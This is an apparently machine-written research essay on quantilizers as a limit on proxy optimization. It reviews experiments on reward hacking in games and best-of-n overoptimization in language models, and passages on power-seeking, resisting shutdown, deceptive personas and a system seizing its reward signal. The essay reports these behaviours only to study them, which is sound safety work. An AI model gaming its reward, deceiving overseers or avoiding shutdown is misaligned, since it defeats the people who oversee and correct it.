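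The number of decisions in a task of a given length depends on what the designers count as a decision. If an agent issues one command or edit for every two minutes of human work, a four-hour task contains 120 decisions and an eight-hour task 240. For an overall factor of 10, the agent could discard about 1.9 percent of the base distribution at each decision in the shorter task and about 1 percent in the longer one. If the designers instead count every token (a word or piece of a word), a task might contain 100,000 decisions, and the agent could discard only about 0.002 percent at each. The term "10 percent quantilizer" could therefore describe almost any agent, from cautious to reckless, unless its designers specify what it selects.

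Whole tasks are the natural unit to quantilize over when the work happens in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that developers can reset. Developers can run many attempts at a programming task from the same starting point and select among the finished programs. The attempts must not affect anything outside the sandbox, because otherwise even the discarded ones could do harm.

Even ten attempts per task would be expensive. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's median daily spending on coding agents reached \$2,400 per researcher in October, so ten attempts at every task would cost about \$24,000 a day. Some of its researchers already spend about that much, since the 90th percentile is \$23,000 a day.

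The extra attempts could greatly improve results. If every four-to-eight-hour task had the same 35 percent chance of success, a 10 percent quantilizer over whole attempts would always succeed, provided it ranked successes above failures. More likely, the 35 percent average combines tasks that agents nearly always finish with tasks they almost never do, and choosing among attempts helps little with either kind. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, so the ranking may also be wrong.

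An agent that sends emails, places orders or negotiates with customers can't make ten attempts and keep only one. But its designers could divide the task into stages and simulate each stage before the agent acts. In the earlier example with 100 steps, an agent using ten stages of ten steps would draw each stage's plan from the top 79 percent, which would keep the overall factor at 10. The total gain would be about 11.3 standard deviations, compared with 5.5 from selecting at every step and 17.5 from selecting whole plans. A task twice as long would need 20 stages of the same length, and the agent could then discard only about 11 percent of the plans for each stage.

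## Does harder selection improve the real result or only the score?

Lowering q can only raise the average proxy score, so a higher score is no evidence that true value has improved. To check, researchers need a task where they can measure true value, such as a game whose rules they wrote. Few have tested an actual quantilizer this way, but many more have tested language models using best-of-n, which resembles a quantilizer with q near 1/n.

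### Three games with the wrong score

In three standard games, Carey gave the learning agent a proxy score that differed from the true reward he cared about. In Mountain Car, a car must climb out of a valley to a finish line and loses a point of true reward for every step. The proxy score is how far to the right the car is at each step. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns true reward for staying up and moving forward, but the proxy score measures only how far it leans forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy score is the ordinary game score, and the true reward is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

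People played 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball as demonstrations. Carey compared his quantilizers, which copied only the top-scoring runs, with a network that copied all the runs and a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to raise its proxy score.

All three reinforcement learning agents gamed the proxy score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. In Mountain Car, at least, the proxy caused the failure, because the same learning method did well when trained on the true reward. Every quantilizer earned more true reward than the reinforcement learning agent in its game.

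Imitation was much harder to beat. Only the 1 percent quantilizer in Hopper clearly did better than imitating everyone. Larger values of q in Hopper, including 10 percent, made no substantial difference, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Hopper was probably the exception because its proxy matched the true reward fairly well in human play. People who leaned further forward also tended to travel further, so the runs with the highest proxy scores were better runs. Under Carey's theory, Video Pinball was the more likely exception. It is the only one of the three games where a quantilizer has a guarantee, because the bumper penalty can only lower the true reward. But the pinball quantilizers showed no clear rise even in proxy score as q fell.

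A shortage of examples may explain that. The top tenth of 380 pinball games is 38 games, and the top hundredth is about four, which is very little for a network to learn from. The top hundredth of the Hopper runs still contained about 38. The guarantee covers a quantilizer that samples exactly from the best part of the base distribution, and Carey's networks only approximate one. A poor result could therefore come from bad selection or from a network that copied the selected examples badly.

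The experiment is also small, with five training runs behind each result. The paper is inconsistent about which quantilizers it tested, since its description of the method gives q from 0.125 to 0.5 but its results show 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The quantilizers' advantage over maximizing a bad proxy appeared in every game and seems reliable, but the differences between one q and another are much less certain.

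### A grid with one false reward

Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilising agent on a grid of 25 tiles. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a cutoff. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles worth 0.1. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps, with cutoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

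All three cutoffs admit the same tiles, the goals and the false goal, so we can easily work out what an agent should earn if it chooses evenly among those tiles.

| Goal tiles | Share of the grid above the cutoff | Expected true reward | Measured true reward at the three cutoffs | Q-learning, a standard maximizing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.031 |
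| 4 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.009 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false tile. The quantilising agent did far better, but its results varied a lot between runs because it settles on one tile, which is either good or worthless. With two or four goals, the averages are close to the predicted values. With one goal, they are lower than predicted, and at a cutoff of 0.8 the agent nearly always ended up on the false tile, so the program can't have been choosing evenly between it and the goal.

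The grid with two goals in effect tests a 12 percent quantilizer, which picks at random from the top three of 25 tiles. It earns a true reward of about 0.6 on average, compared with 0.16 for picking from all 25 at random. A 4 percent quantilizer would pick only the top tile, which is the false one, and earn no true reward, while its observed reward would be 1, up from about 0.93 for the 12 percent quantilizer.

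The agent's guaranteed maximum loss, which would be 0.36 with one false tile in 25, doesn't apply here because it requires high rewards to be plentiful, and most of these tiles are worth only 0.1. With a single goal tile, the agent lost between 0.52 and 0.85 per step compared with an agent that always stayed on the goal.

Adding randomness without a cutoff helped very little. A softmax agent, which chooses higher-valued actions more often but rules none out, earned between 0.03 and 0.11 in true reward and gave up much more observed reward than the quantilising agent.

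Selecting less hard may sometimes lower the score only a little. In CoastRunners, the boat that went in circles scored only about 20 percent more than a boat that won the race. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilizer could therefore choose from a large range of winning strategies by giving up only about 20 percent of the score.

### Selecting answers from language models

For language models, the proxy is usually a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when developers select too hard on a reward model. The study used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on that model's labels. With enough selection on the proxy, the gold-standard score started to fall.

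They also found that larger language models gained less from selection but reached their best gold score at about the same KL divergence from the base distribution. So a more capable base model didn't make it safe to select much harder. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. These models are several generations old, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact divergence at which any gold score peaked.

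Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true value can change as n grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Lowering a quantilizer's q improves the real result as long as the newly excluded actions are worse, on average, than the ones that remain. The real result peaks at the q where these two averages are equal.

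In a worked example from Khalaf and colleagues, true value rises with the proxy score up to about the 92nd percentile, then drops to zero at the very top. On a scale where the best possible output is worth 1, a random draw is worth 0.19. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13 and falls to 0.27 at n = 100. Applying the same curve to quantilizers gives 0.78 for q = 0.1 and 0.16 for q = 0.01. The quantilizer's peak is near q = 0.135, so the 10 percent quantilizer is slightly past its peak, while best-of-10 is slightly short of its own. The locations of these peaks depend on the formula the researchers chose, so they aren't evidence about real systems, but the example does show that the peak for best-of-n can't simply be converted into a peak for q.

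The same paper claims to prove that the curve for best-of-n changes direction at most once, for any bounded true reward. That can't be true in general. Suppose outputs are good if they rank between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. A single draw is good 49 percent of the time, best-of-10 about 90 percent, best-of-1,000 about 10 percent and best-of-100,000 nearly always, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds if true value changes direction at most once along the ranking. Otherwise, a developer who searches for a single peak may settle on the wrong one.

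In the main experiment, a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. One reward model served as the ground truth. The researchers trained much smaller proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preference labels, in some cases with 25 percent label noise.

In some runs, true reward rose and then collapsed. The collapse was sharper when the labels were noisy or the proxy was trained on less data. In other runs, true reward fell as soon as selection began, so the best choice was no selection. In a few, it recovered at high n. The paper plots the peaks but doesn't list their values, and they vary too much between runs to set a standard n.

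Khalaf and colleagues also ran a controlled test on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The proxy scores matched the true scores except in a top slice, where the researchers reversed the order. With only the top 5 percent reversed, a well-tuned softer method beat best-of-n by about 10 percent once n reached roughly 50. This error wouldn't affect a 10 percent quantilizer, because reordering the top 5 percent doesn't change which outputs are in the top 10 percent. A 1 percent quantilizer would draw only from the worst outputs in the reversed slice.

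### The same questions with different scorers

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues used problems with known answers, so they didn't need a second reward model to represent the truth. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and used four reward models to choose among them. The table gives the relative change in accuracy at n = 8,192, compared with taking one answer at random. GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths problems, and MATH is a harder set.

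| Model and task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20% | +47% | +133% | +102% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3% | +15% | +42% | +22% |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |
| Phi-3-Small, MATH | −5% | +5% | +20% | +8% |

Choosing the best of 8,192 answers made Mistral-7B much worse at GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, and much better with ArmoRM, the largest. With OASST, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of answers to choose from increased. In some other combinations, it kept rising across the whole range. The standard errors are about 1 or 2 points for GSM8K and about 3 to 12 for MATH, so some of the small differences may be noise, but the differences between good and bad reward models are too large to be noise.

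Huang and colleagues also tested a more restrained method that partly resembles a quantilizer. It discards answers below a cutoff and weights the rest by how far they exceed it, which limits how much likelier any one answer can become. With OASST, a poor scorer, Mistral-7B gained 4 percent on GSM8K at the best setting they tried, instead of losing 12 percent, and gained 10 percent on MATH instead of losing 20 percent. With ArmoRM, a good scorer, it gained 53 percent on GSM8K, compared with 64 percent for plain best-of-n.

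Their theory helps to explain why the right amount of selection differs between tasks. Suppose designers know ε, the root-mean-square error of the proxy under the base distribution. The inequality behind the paper's analysis gives a limit on a quantilizer's expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q_q}\big[\,|U(a)-V(a)|\,\big] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{q}}$$

If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, a 10 percent quantilizer's expected error is at most 0.32. At q = 0.01 the bound rises to 1, the largest possible error, so the bound no longer provides any guarantee.

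Selecting harder is worthwhile only if good answers are rare enough to need it. On pass-or-fail tasks, the theory suggests an n of about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where p is the base distribution's success rate, up to a constant that the theory leaves open. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 5 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 230 for one it gets right once in a hundred tries. Huang and colleagues point out that in practice it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual question.

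Better scorers also raise the peak in true reward, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports best-of-n tests with 8,192 responses per prompt and 0.6-billion-parameter proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in true reward rose linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Five hundred times as much data increases that square root by only about 40 percent. A developer can therefore gain more from harder selection by collecting more comparisons, but each further improvement takes far more data than the last.

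### How errors at the top bring true value back down

Kwa and colleagues showed that the tail of the proxy's errors determines the outcome of very hard selection. At moderate values of q, the frequency of large errors matters too. In the made-up example below, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of it. In the second column, the errors follow a bell curve of the same width. In the other two columns, the proxy is exact except for a few actions, whose scores it inflates by 100, as a crude stand-in for a heavy tail.

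| q | Bell-curve errors | Huge errors in 1% of actions | Huge errors in 5% of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the average gain in true value over the base distribution. When errors follow a bell curve, half of the apparent gain is real at every q, so a smaller q is always better. When 1 percent of actions have huge errors, true value peaks near q = 0.05, and at q = 0.01 only actions that score well because of those errors remain. When 5 percent of actions have such errors, true value peaks at about q = 0.17, so a 10 percent quantilizer selects too hard.

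The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, doesn't reliably prevent this collapse. Suppose an action with a base probability of one in a million has a false score of 10 million. A system that takes it 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average score by about 100,000. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, compared with 2.30 for a 10 percent quantilizer. But the action is now 10,000 times as likely as it was at base, whereas the quantilizer can make it at most 10 times as likely.

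Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world. But light tails don't rule out harm. Selecting answers by OASST score lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy well below its unselected level, which independent errors can't do, so OASST's errors must have tended to raise the scores of wrong answers.

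### Where 10 percent falls

The best cutoff was below 10 percent in some experiments and above it in others. In Hopper, the 1 percent quantilizer did better than the 10 percent one. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, imitation did better than any quantilizer, so 10 percent was too strict, unless the networks had too few runs to copy. On the grid with two goals, 12 percent was the best cutoff available. For language models with good scorers, accuracy sometimes kept rising up to n = 8,192, and in those cases best-of-10 would stop far too early. With the worst of Khalaf and colleagues' proxies, any selection made the real result worse.

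Much of this variation comes from how many of the top-scoring tenth of attempts are false successes, which depends on the scorer, and from how often the base distribution succeeds. If the scorer ranks attempts reliably, a 10 percent quantilizer is too weak only for tasks where the base distribution succeeds in less than a tenth of its attempts.

A developer can estimate the peak by measuring true value for a sample of outputs and comparing those near the cutoff with those above it. Khalaf and colleagues propose a one-time calibration like this for best-of-n, with a more expensive judge supplying the true scores. A smaller q leaves fewer outputs to measure, since a sample of 1,000 has 100 in the top tenth, 10 in the top hundredth and one in the top thousandth. The sample may also miss the rare disasters that the cost bound is meant to limit, so the q with the best measured value could still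 be too small to be safe.

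## Can selecting from a trusted model match a system trained without limits?

Even with a perfectly reliable score, a quantilizer can choose only among answers that its base distribution produces, and generating each answer costs money. A rival developer can spend the same money on training a model, which may then learn to give answers that the base distribution would hardly ever produce.

### What each answer costs

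The simple way to run a quantilizer takes about 1/q draws per answer, so Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, expects a developer to do better with a bigger model trained for longer. Whether that is true depends on how many answers the developer needs, because the developer pays for training once but for the extra draws on every answer. Suppose each draw from the base model costs 1 cent, so a 10 percent quantilizer costs 10 cents per answer. A rival spends an extra \$50 million to train a bigger model that gives equally good answers in one draw at 3 cents each. The rival saves 7 cents per answer and recovers the \$50 million after about 700 million answers. If the bigger model matched a 1 percent quantilizer, which costs \$1 per answer, the rival would recover the money after only about 50 million answers. Jermyn's argument is therefore stronger for a popular chatbot than for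 a system that works on a few thousand valuable research problems.

A developer with limited computing power also has a reason to prefer best-of-n to a true quantilizer, because no way of choosing from a given set of samples gets a higher proxy score than picking the highest-scoring one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this fact to compare best-of-n with systems that make no output more than M times as likely as the base model does, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

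If q is one in a million, waiting for a good action to turn up by chance is impractical, so the system has to search for one. Commenters on Taylor's 2015 post suggested handling this case by training two systems against each other. One is an AI that chooses actions, and the other bets, at fixed odds, that a given action came from the AI and not from the base distribution. The odds can be set so that the bettor profits from any kind of action the AI takes more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. An AI trained to prevent those profits would stay within that limit without having to draw 1/q samples.

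The cap then covers only patterns the bettor can learn to recognise. Suppose the base takes a disastrous action once in a billion decisions and the AI takes it once in a million. That is a thousandfold increase, but the action would probably not appear in 100,000 training examples from either system, so the bettor would have no examples of it to learn from.

### Moving the cost into training

Developers can also draw and rank the answers in advance, then train a second model to give the selected kind of answer directly. Several groups have done this for best-of-n. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* describes having to draw n samples for each answer as a significant practical drawback, and it trains a model on the best and worst of each set of n. *BOND* (2024) works out exactly how best-of-n changes the probability of each output and trains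 a model to match the result. The trained model takes less compute to run but is harder to change. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that developers can use a new reward model in best-of-n immediately, whereas learning-based methods require retraining.

A commenter on Jermyn's post describes an even simpler method. If the training data records each example's score, the developer can ask the model for an output from the top 5 percent of scores. A model that has learned the data perfectly then acts as a 5 percent quantilizer with only one draw.

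A perfect copy of a quantilizer keeps the cap on how much likelier an action can become, but real training doesn't guarantee a perfect copy. The objectives in *BoNBoN* have the best-of-n distribution as their solution only in the limit of infinite data. Suppose the base produces a certain disaster once in a million answers, so a 10 percent quantilizer produces it at most once in 100,000. A student model that produces the disaster once in 1,000 answers, but otherwise copies the quantilizer perfectly, has an average training loss only 0.001 nats worse than a perfect copy. If the student learns from 10,000 selected answers, there is at least a 90 percent chance that none of them contains the disaster. Training therefore does almost nothing to determine how often the student produces the disaster, and the rate could just as well be lower than the quantilizer's as higher.

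Repeated training loosens the cap further. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes methods that update the reference model during training. If each round's student became the next round's base, three rounds of best-of-10 could make an output 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original model, even though each round raised its probability by at most a factor of 10.

Developers could put the cap back, because a language model can calculate the probability it would give to any text. Let S(a) be the student's probability for answer a, and D(a) the base distribution's. The developer accepts the student's answer with probability

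$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{D(a)}{q\,S(a)}\right)$$

and otherwise draws a fresh answer from the base. No answer can then become more than 1/q + 1 times likelier than under the base, or 11 times for q = 0.1, and the developer pays for one or two draws and a check instead of ten draws.

The check works well only if the student stays very close to the base. Suppose the student words its answers slightly differently, so that its typical answers are 0.01 nats per token more likely under the student than under the base. Over 1,000 tokens that adds up to 10 nats, or a factor of about 22,000, so the developer would reject nearly every answer and fall back on the base. The system would still be safe by the cost bound, but it would lose the performance the student was supposed to provide.

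### What reinforcement learning adds

In games such as Go, reinforcement learning has taken programs from weak play to well above human level. Random play is so unlikely to produce a whole game of that quality that a quantilizer sampling from it would not find one at any practical q. Language models start out much more capable, and researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what they can already do.

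The dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker marks each answer to a maths or programming problem as right or wrong. Researchers measure what a model can solve with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. This equals the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect scorer. By the p/q rule, a quantilizer with q = 1/k and the same scorer does at least as well. A model's published pass@256 is therefore a lower bound on the success rate of a 0.4 percent quantilizer based on it, and its pass@10 is a lower bound for a 10 percent quantilizer.

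Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percent with 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

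Some correct answers at high k might be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind them. The base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest primary-school maths problems it solved. The results for code showed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

On a set of 821 harder maths problems, the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 points above the pass@1 of every trained version. A 0.4 percent quantilizer built on the base model, with a perfect checker, would therefore beat a single answer from any of the trained models. But a rival can also draw many answers from its trained model and choose the best. With 10 answers each, the trained model would probably still be ahead, so a 10 percent quantilizer built on the base model would lose.

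*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved them in 23.5 percent of single random attempts on average, and solved each one within 64 attempts. On those figures, a 1.6 percent quantilizer would solve all of them, and a 10 percent quantilizer would succeed at least 16 percent of the time on even the hardest problem.

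All these conversions assume that something checks every answer while the system is in use. A trained model needs its checker only during training, but a quantilizer needs a reliable score for every answer it ranks. A programming team may be able to score answers by running tests, but a team that wants the best of 256 research proposals probably has no comparably reliable method. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical usefulness.

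*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes an algorithm that needs no checker. It samples from a sharpened version of the base distribution, in which each answer's probability is raised to a power, favouring answers that were already likely. With one answer per problem, it matches and sometimes beats a leading reinforcement learning method. It isn't a quantilizer, because there is no fixed limit on how much it can increase the probability of the most likely answers. But it makes unusual answers rarer relative to ordinary ones, so it may be fairly safe if disastrous answers are unusual under the base distribution.

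### Evidence that training goes further

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. Standard training makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can't raise pass@256 and can only concentrate the model on fewer kinds of solution. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

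The same kind of training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it made more problems unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training can therefore reach answers that a 0.4 percent quantilizer would rarely find, though standard training loses more problems than it gains among those solvable within 256 attempts.

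Reinforcement learning also depends on what the base model can do. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first correct answer. The table uses 1/k as a rough success rate for a problem first solved on attempt k, and adds how a quantilizer with a perfect scorer would perform.

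| Difficulty | Attempts until a correct answer | q needed for certain success | Success of a 10 percent quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Medium | 2 to 8 | 0.5 to 0.125 | 100% |
| Hard | over 8, up to 32 | 0.125 to 0.031 | 31% to 100% |
| Frontier | over 32, up to 256 | 0.031 to 0.004 | 4% to 31% |
| Beyond | over 256 | below 0.004 | below 4% |

Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When Cai and colleagues added a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 frontier and beyond problems in each of three training rounds, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base at every k. A quantilizer can't get this kind of improvement by lowering q. Its developers could train the base on the teacher's solutions too, but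 they would then have to trust the teacher.

Other work from 2026 mostly finds that training builds on what the model already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only one reasoning strategy extended it from short problems to longer ones, but their accuracy levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent. A model that had learned two strategies did better because training could select between them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. According to *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model can learn the intended strategy and then switch to a brittle substitute on harder, unfamiliar problems.

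Some evidence points the other way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that short training mainly improves formatting, but that sustained training adds a modest real gain in reasoning. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites work in which trained models produced solutions absent from the base model.

For short problems with a reliable checker, selection can probably recover most of what current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds to a small open model, but often only if q is well below 0.1. Long tasks may be different. Yue and colleagues suggest that training may have added so little in their experiments because the models did not interact repeatedly with an environment.

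Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A base model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task in about one attempt in 38,000. If training raises that to 99 percent per step, the trained model succeeds in 37 percent of its attempts. To match it, a quantilizer that selects among the base model's whole attempts would need a q of about 0.00007. That takes around 14,000 attempts per task and raises the limit on expected hidden harm to around 14,000 times the base model's level.

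### A weak trusted base or a strong doubtful one

A developer could avoid such a tiny q by using the trained model as the base. But the bound on the quantilizer's hidden harm would then be a multiple of the trained model's hidden harm, and training may already have made harmful actions much more common than they were among people.

In the earlier research task, the base succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and causes a catastrophe once in a billion. Suppose that base is a model of careful human researchers, and that a frontier model succeeds half the time but causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 attempts. A 10 percent quantilizer based on the frontier model always succeeds, with up to a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. A company that ran it on a million such problems a day could expect up to 100 catastrophes a day. A 10 percent quantilizer based on the human model is far safer, but it succeeds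 only 1 percent of the time.

The safer choice in this example is a much smaller q on the human model. At q = 0.002, it succeeds half the time and is at least 20 times safer than running the frontier model without selection, but it takes 500 draws per answer. We can therefore infer little about a system's safety from a q of 10 percent unless its developers also tell us which model it samples from.

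A model of human behaviour may not be trustworthy either. Jermyn notes that a prompt asking for a good person's plan also fits people who wrongly think they are good. As q shrinks, the selected answers come from increasingly unlikely authors. The model might imitate a biologist more capable than anyone likely to be alive, or an ordinary biologist having the best insight of their life. It might also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist.

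A 10 percent quantilizer can make such a character's answers at most 10 times more likely. But if the character writes one in a million of the base's answers, a quantilizer with q set to one in a million might choose the character's answers every time. Improving the base in small steps might avoid a sudden jump to such a character, but Jermyn thinks there could be a continuous path from an ordinary human to a very dangerous model.

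The cost bound needs only a finite average hidden cost under the base, although a commenter on his post says the guarantee disappears if hidden cost has no upper limit. But one kind of extremely rare and extremely harmful disaster could account for most of that average without appearing in the samples that developers examine.

### Can a quantilizer seek power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that the tendency to seek power, usually associated with maximizers, extends to many other agents, including quantilizers. Its simplest example is a game of Pac-Man in which the player can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 points to these three outcomes, and a maximizer chooses to survive in four of them because survival keeps more options open. For the same reason,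 most goals might lead a capable agent to avoid being switched off.

The theorem for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. In the Pac-Man example, Pac-Man survives two times in three when outcomes are drawn from this distribution. A quantilizer's choices, averaged over all six ways of assigning the points, also lead to survival two times in three, whatever the value of q. So on average over goals, selection makes survival no more likely than it is under the base distribution.

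The theorem applies to a uniform base, and a trusted base can be very different. If one person in 10,000 would resist being taken off a task because they wanted to finish it, a 10 percent quantilizer based on people would resist at most once in 1,000 tasks, even with a goal that rewarded resistance. The theorem is more worrying for a quantilizer based on AI agents that have already learned to keep their options open.

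### A penalty instead of a cap

The usual KL penalty limits a model's average departure from its base but puts no fixed cap on any single action. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi(a) \propto D(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}$$

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

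The largest increase in a single action's probability depends on the rewards. If they range from 0 to 1, the ideal penalized system makes any action at most e^(1/β) times as likely as under the base, which is about 22,000 times for β = 0.1. Guaranteeing a limit of 10 times requires a β of at least 0.43. At that setting, if the base succeeds at a pass-or-fail task 10 percent of the time, the penalized system succeeds 53 percent of the time, while a 10 percent quantilizer always succeeds.

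In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) also warn that developers measure the divergence from a model that imitates trusted people, not from the people themselves. An ideal imitator must allow for different things people might do in a situation it has never seen. For every theory of how they behave, another theory fits all the evidence so far but predicts that they will switch to some simple new behaviour after a certain event. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the imitator has to give it a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ).

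A trained system can exploit this by waiting for something new to happen and then switching to a simple strategy for getting reward, such as taking control of the reward signal. The switch adds at most about Δ bits of divergence, even if no real person would ever behave that way. More training data helps very little, because as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

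Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by training a language model to play a teacher, with more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive. They gave it a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. The teacher used much of its budget early on to learn to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. An automated judge preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat version 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat version 89 percent. This failure was far from catastrophic, and the researchers say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure they predict.

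A 10-nat budget allows a quantilizer with q as small as about 1 in 22,000. A 10 percent quantilizer uses only 2.3 nats if it selects whole conversations, but it would use 20 nats within nine replies if it selected each of the teacher's replies separately. Cohen and colleagues similarly advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

As a remedy, they propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any theory of how the trusted people act that is still plausible. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people would.

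The same remedy would work for a quantilizer. It makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the pessimistic imitator does, so it also makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the real people do. The cost bound would then apply to the people the developers trust, not just to a model of them. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues expect it to perform somewhat above human level, but below the best an advanced system could achieve, and it would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

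## When would a weaker but safer system be good enough?

How weak a safer system can be depends on what its developer needs it for. The developer might need it to match an unrestricted rival on every task, just to be worth using on some tasks, or to do one particular job that makes rivals' systems less dangerous. The objection that a 10 percent quantilizer is too weak is convincing in the first case but much less so in the other two.

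### Matching a rival on every task

Suppose two developers use the same base distribution and the same ranking, but one runs a 10 percent quantilizer and its rival uses a smaller q. If no scores are tied, the chance that the cautious developer gets the better result on a given task is

$$\frac{q_{\text{rival}}}{2 \times 0.1}$$

A 10 percent quantilizer has a 5 percent chance of outscoring a 1 percent quantilizer, and a one in 200,000 chance of outscoring a rival that draws from the top millionth. These odds hold however the scores are distributed. A rival that trains its system with no cap may do better still by finding actions the base distribution never produces. A 10 percent quantilizer therefore can't realistically match such rivals everywhere.

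Losing these comparisons matters most when only the winner gets paid. In an auction for a building contract, the firm with the second-best bid gets nothing, even if it lost by a dollar. But a bug fix that works is worth the same to the programmer whatever other systems can do.

### Being worth using on some tasks

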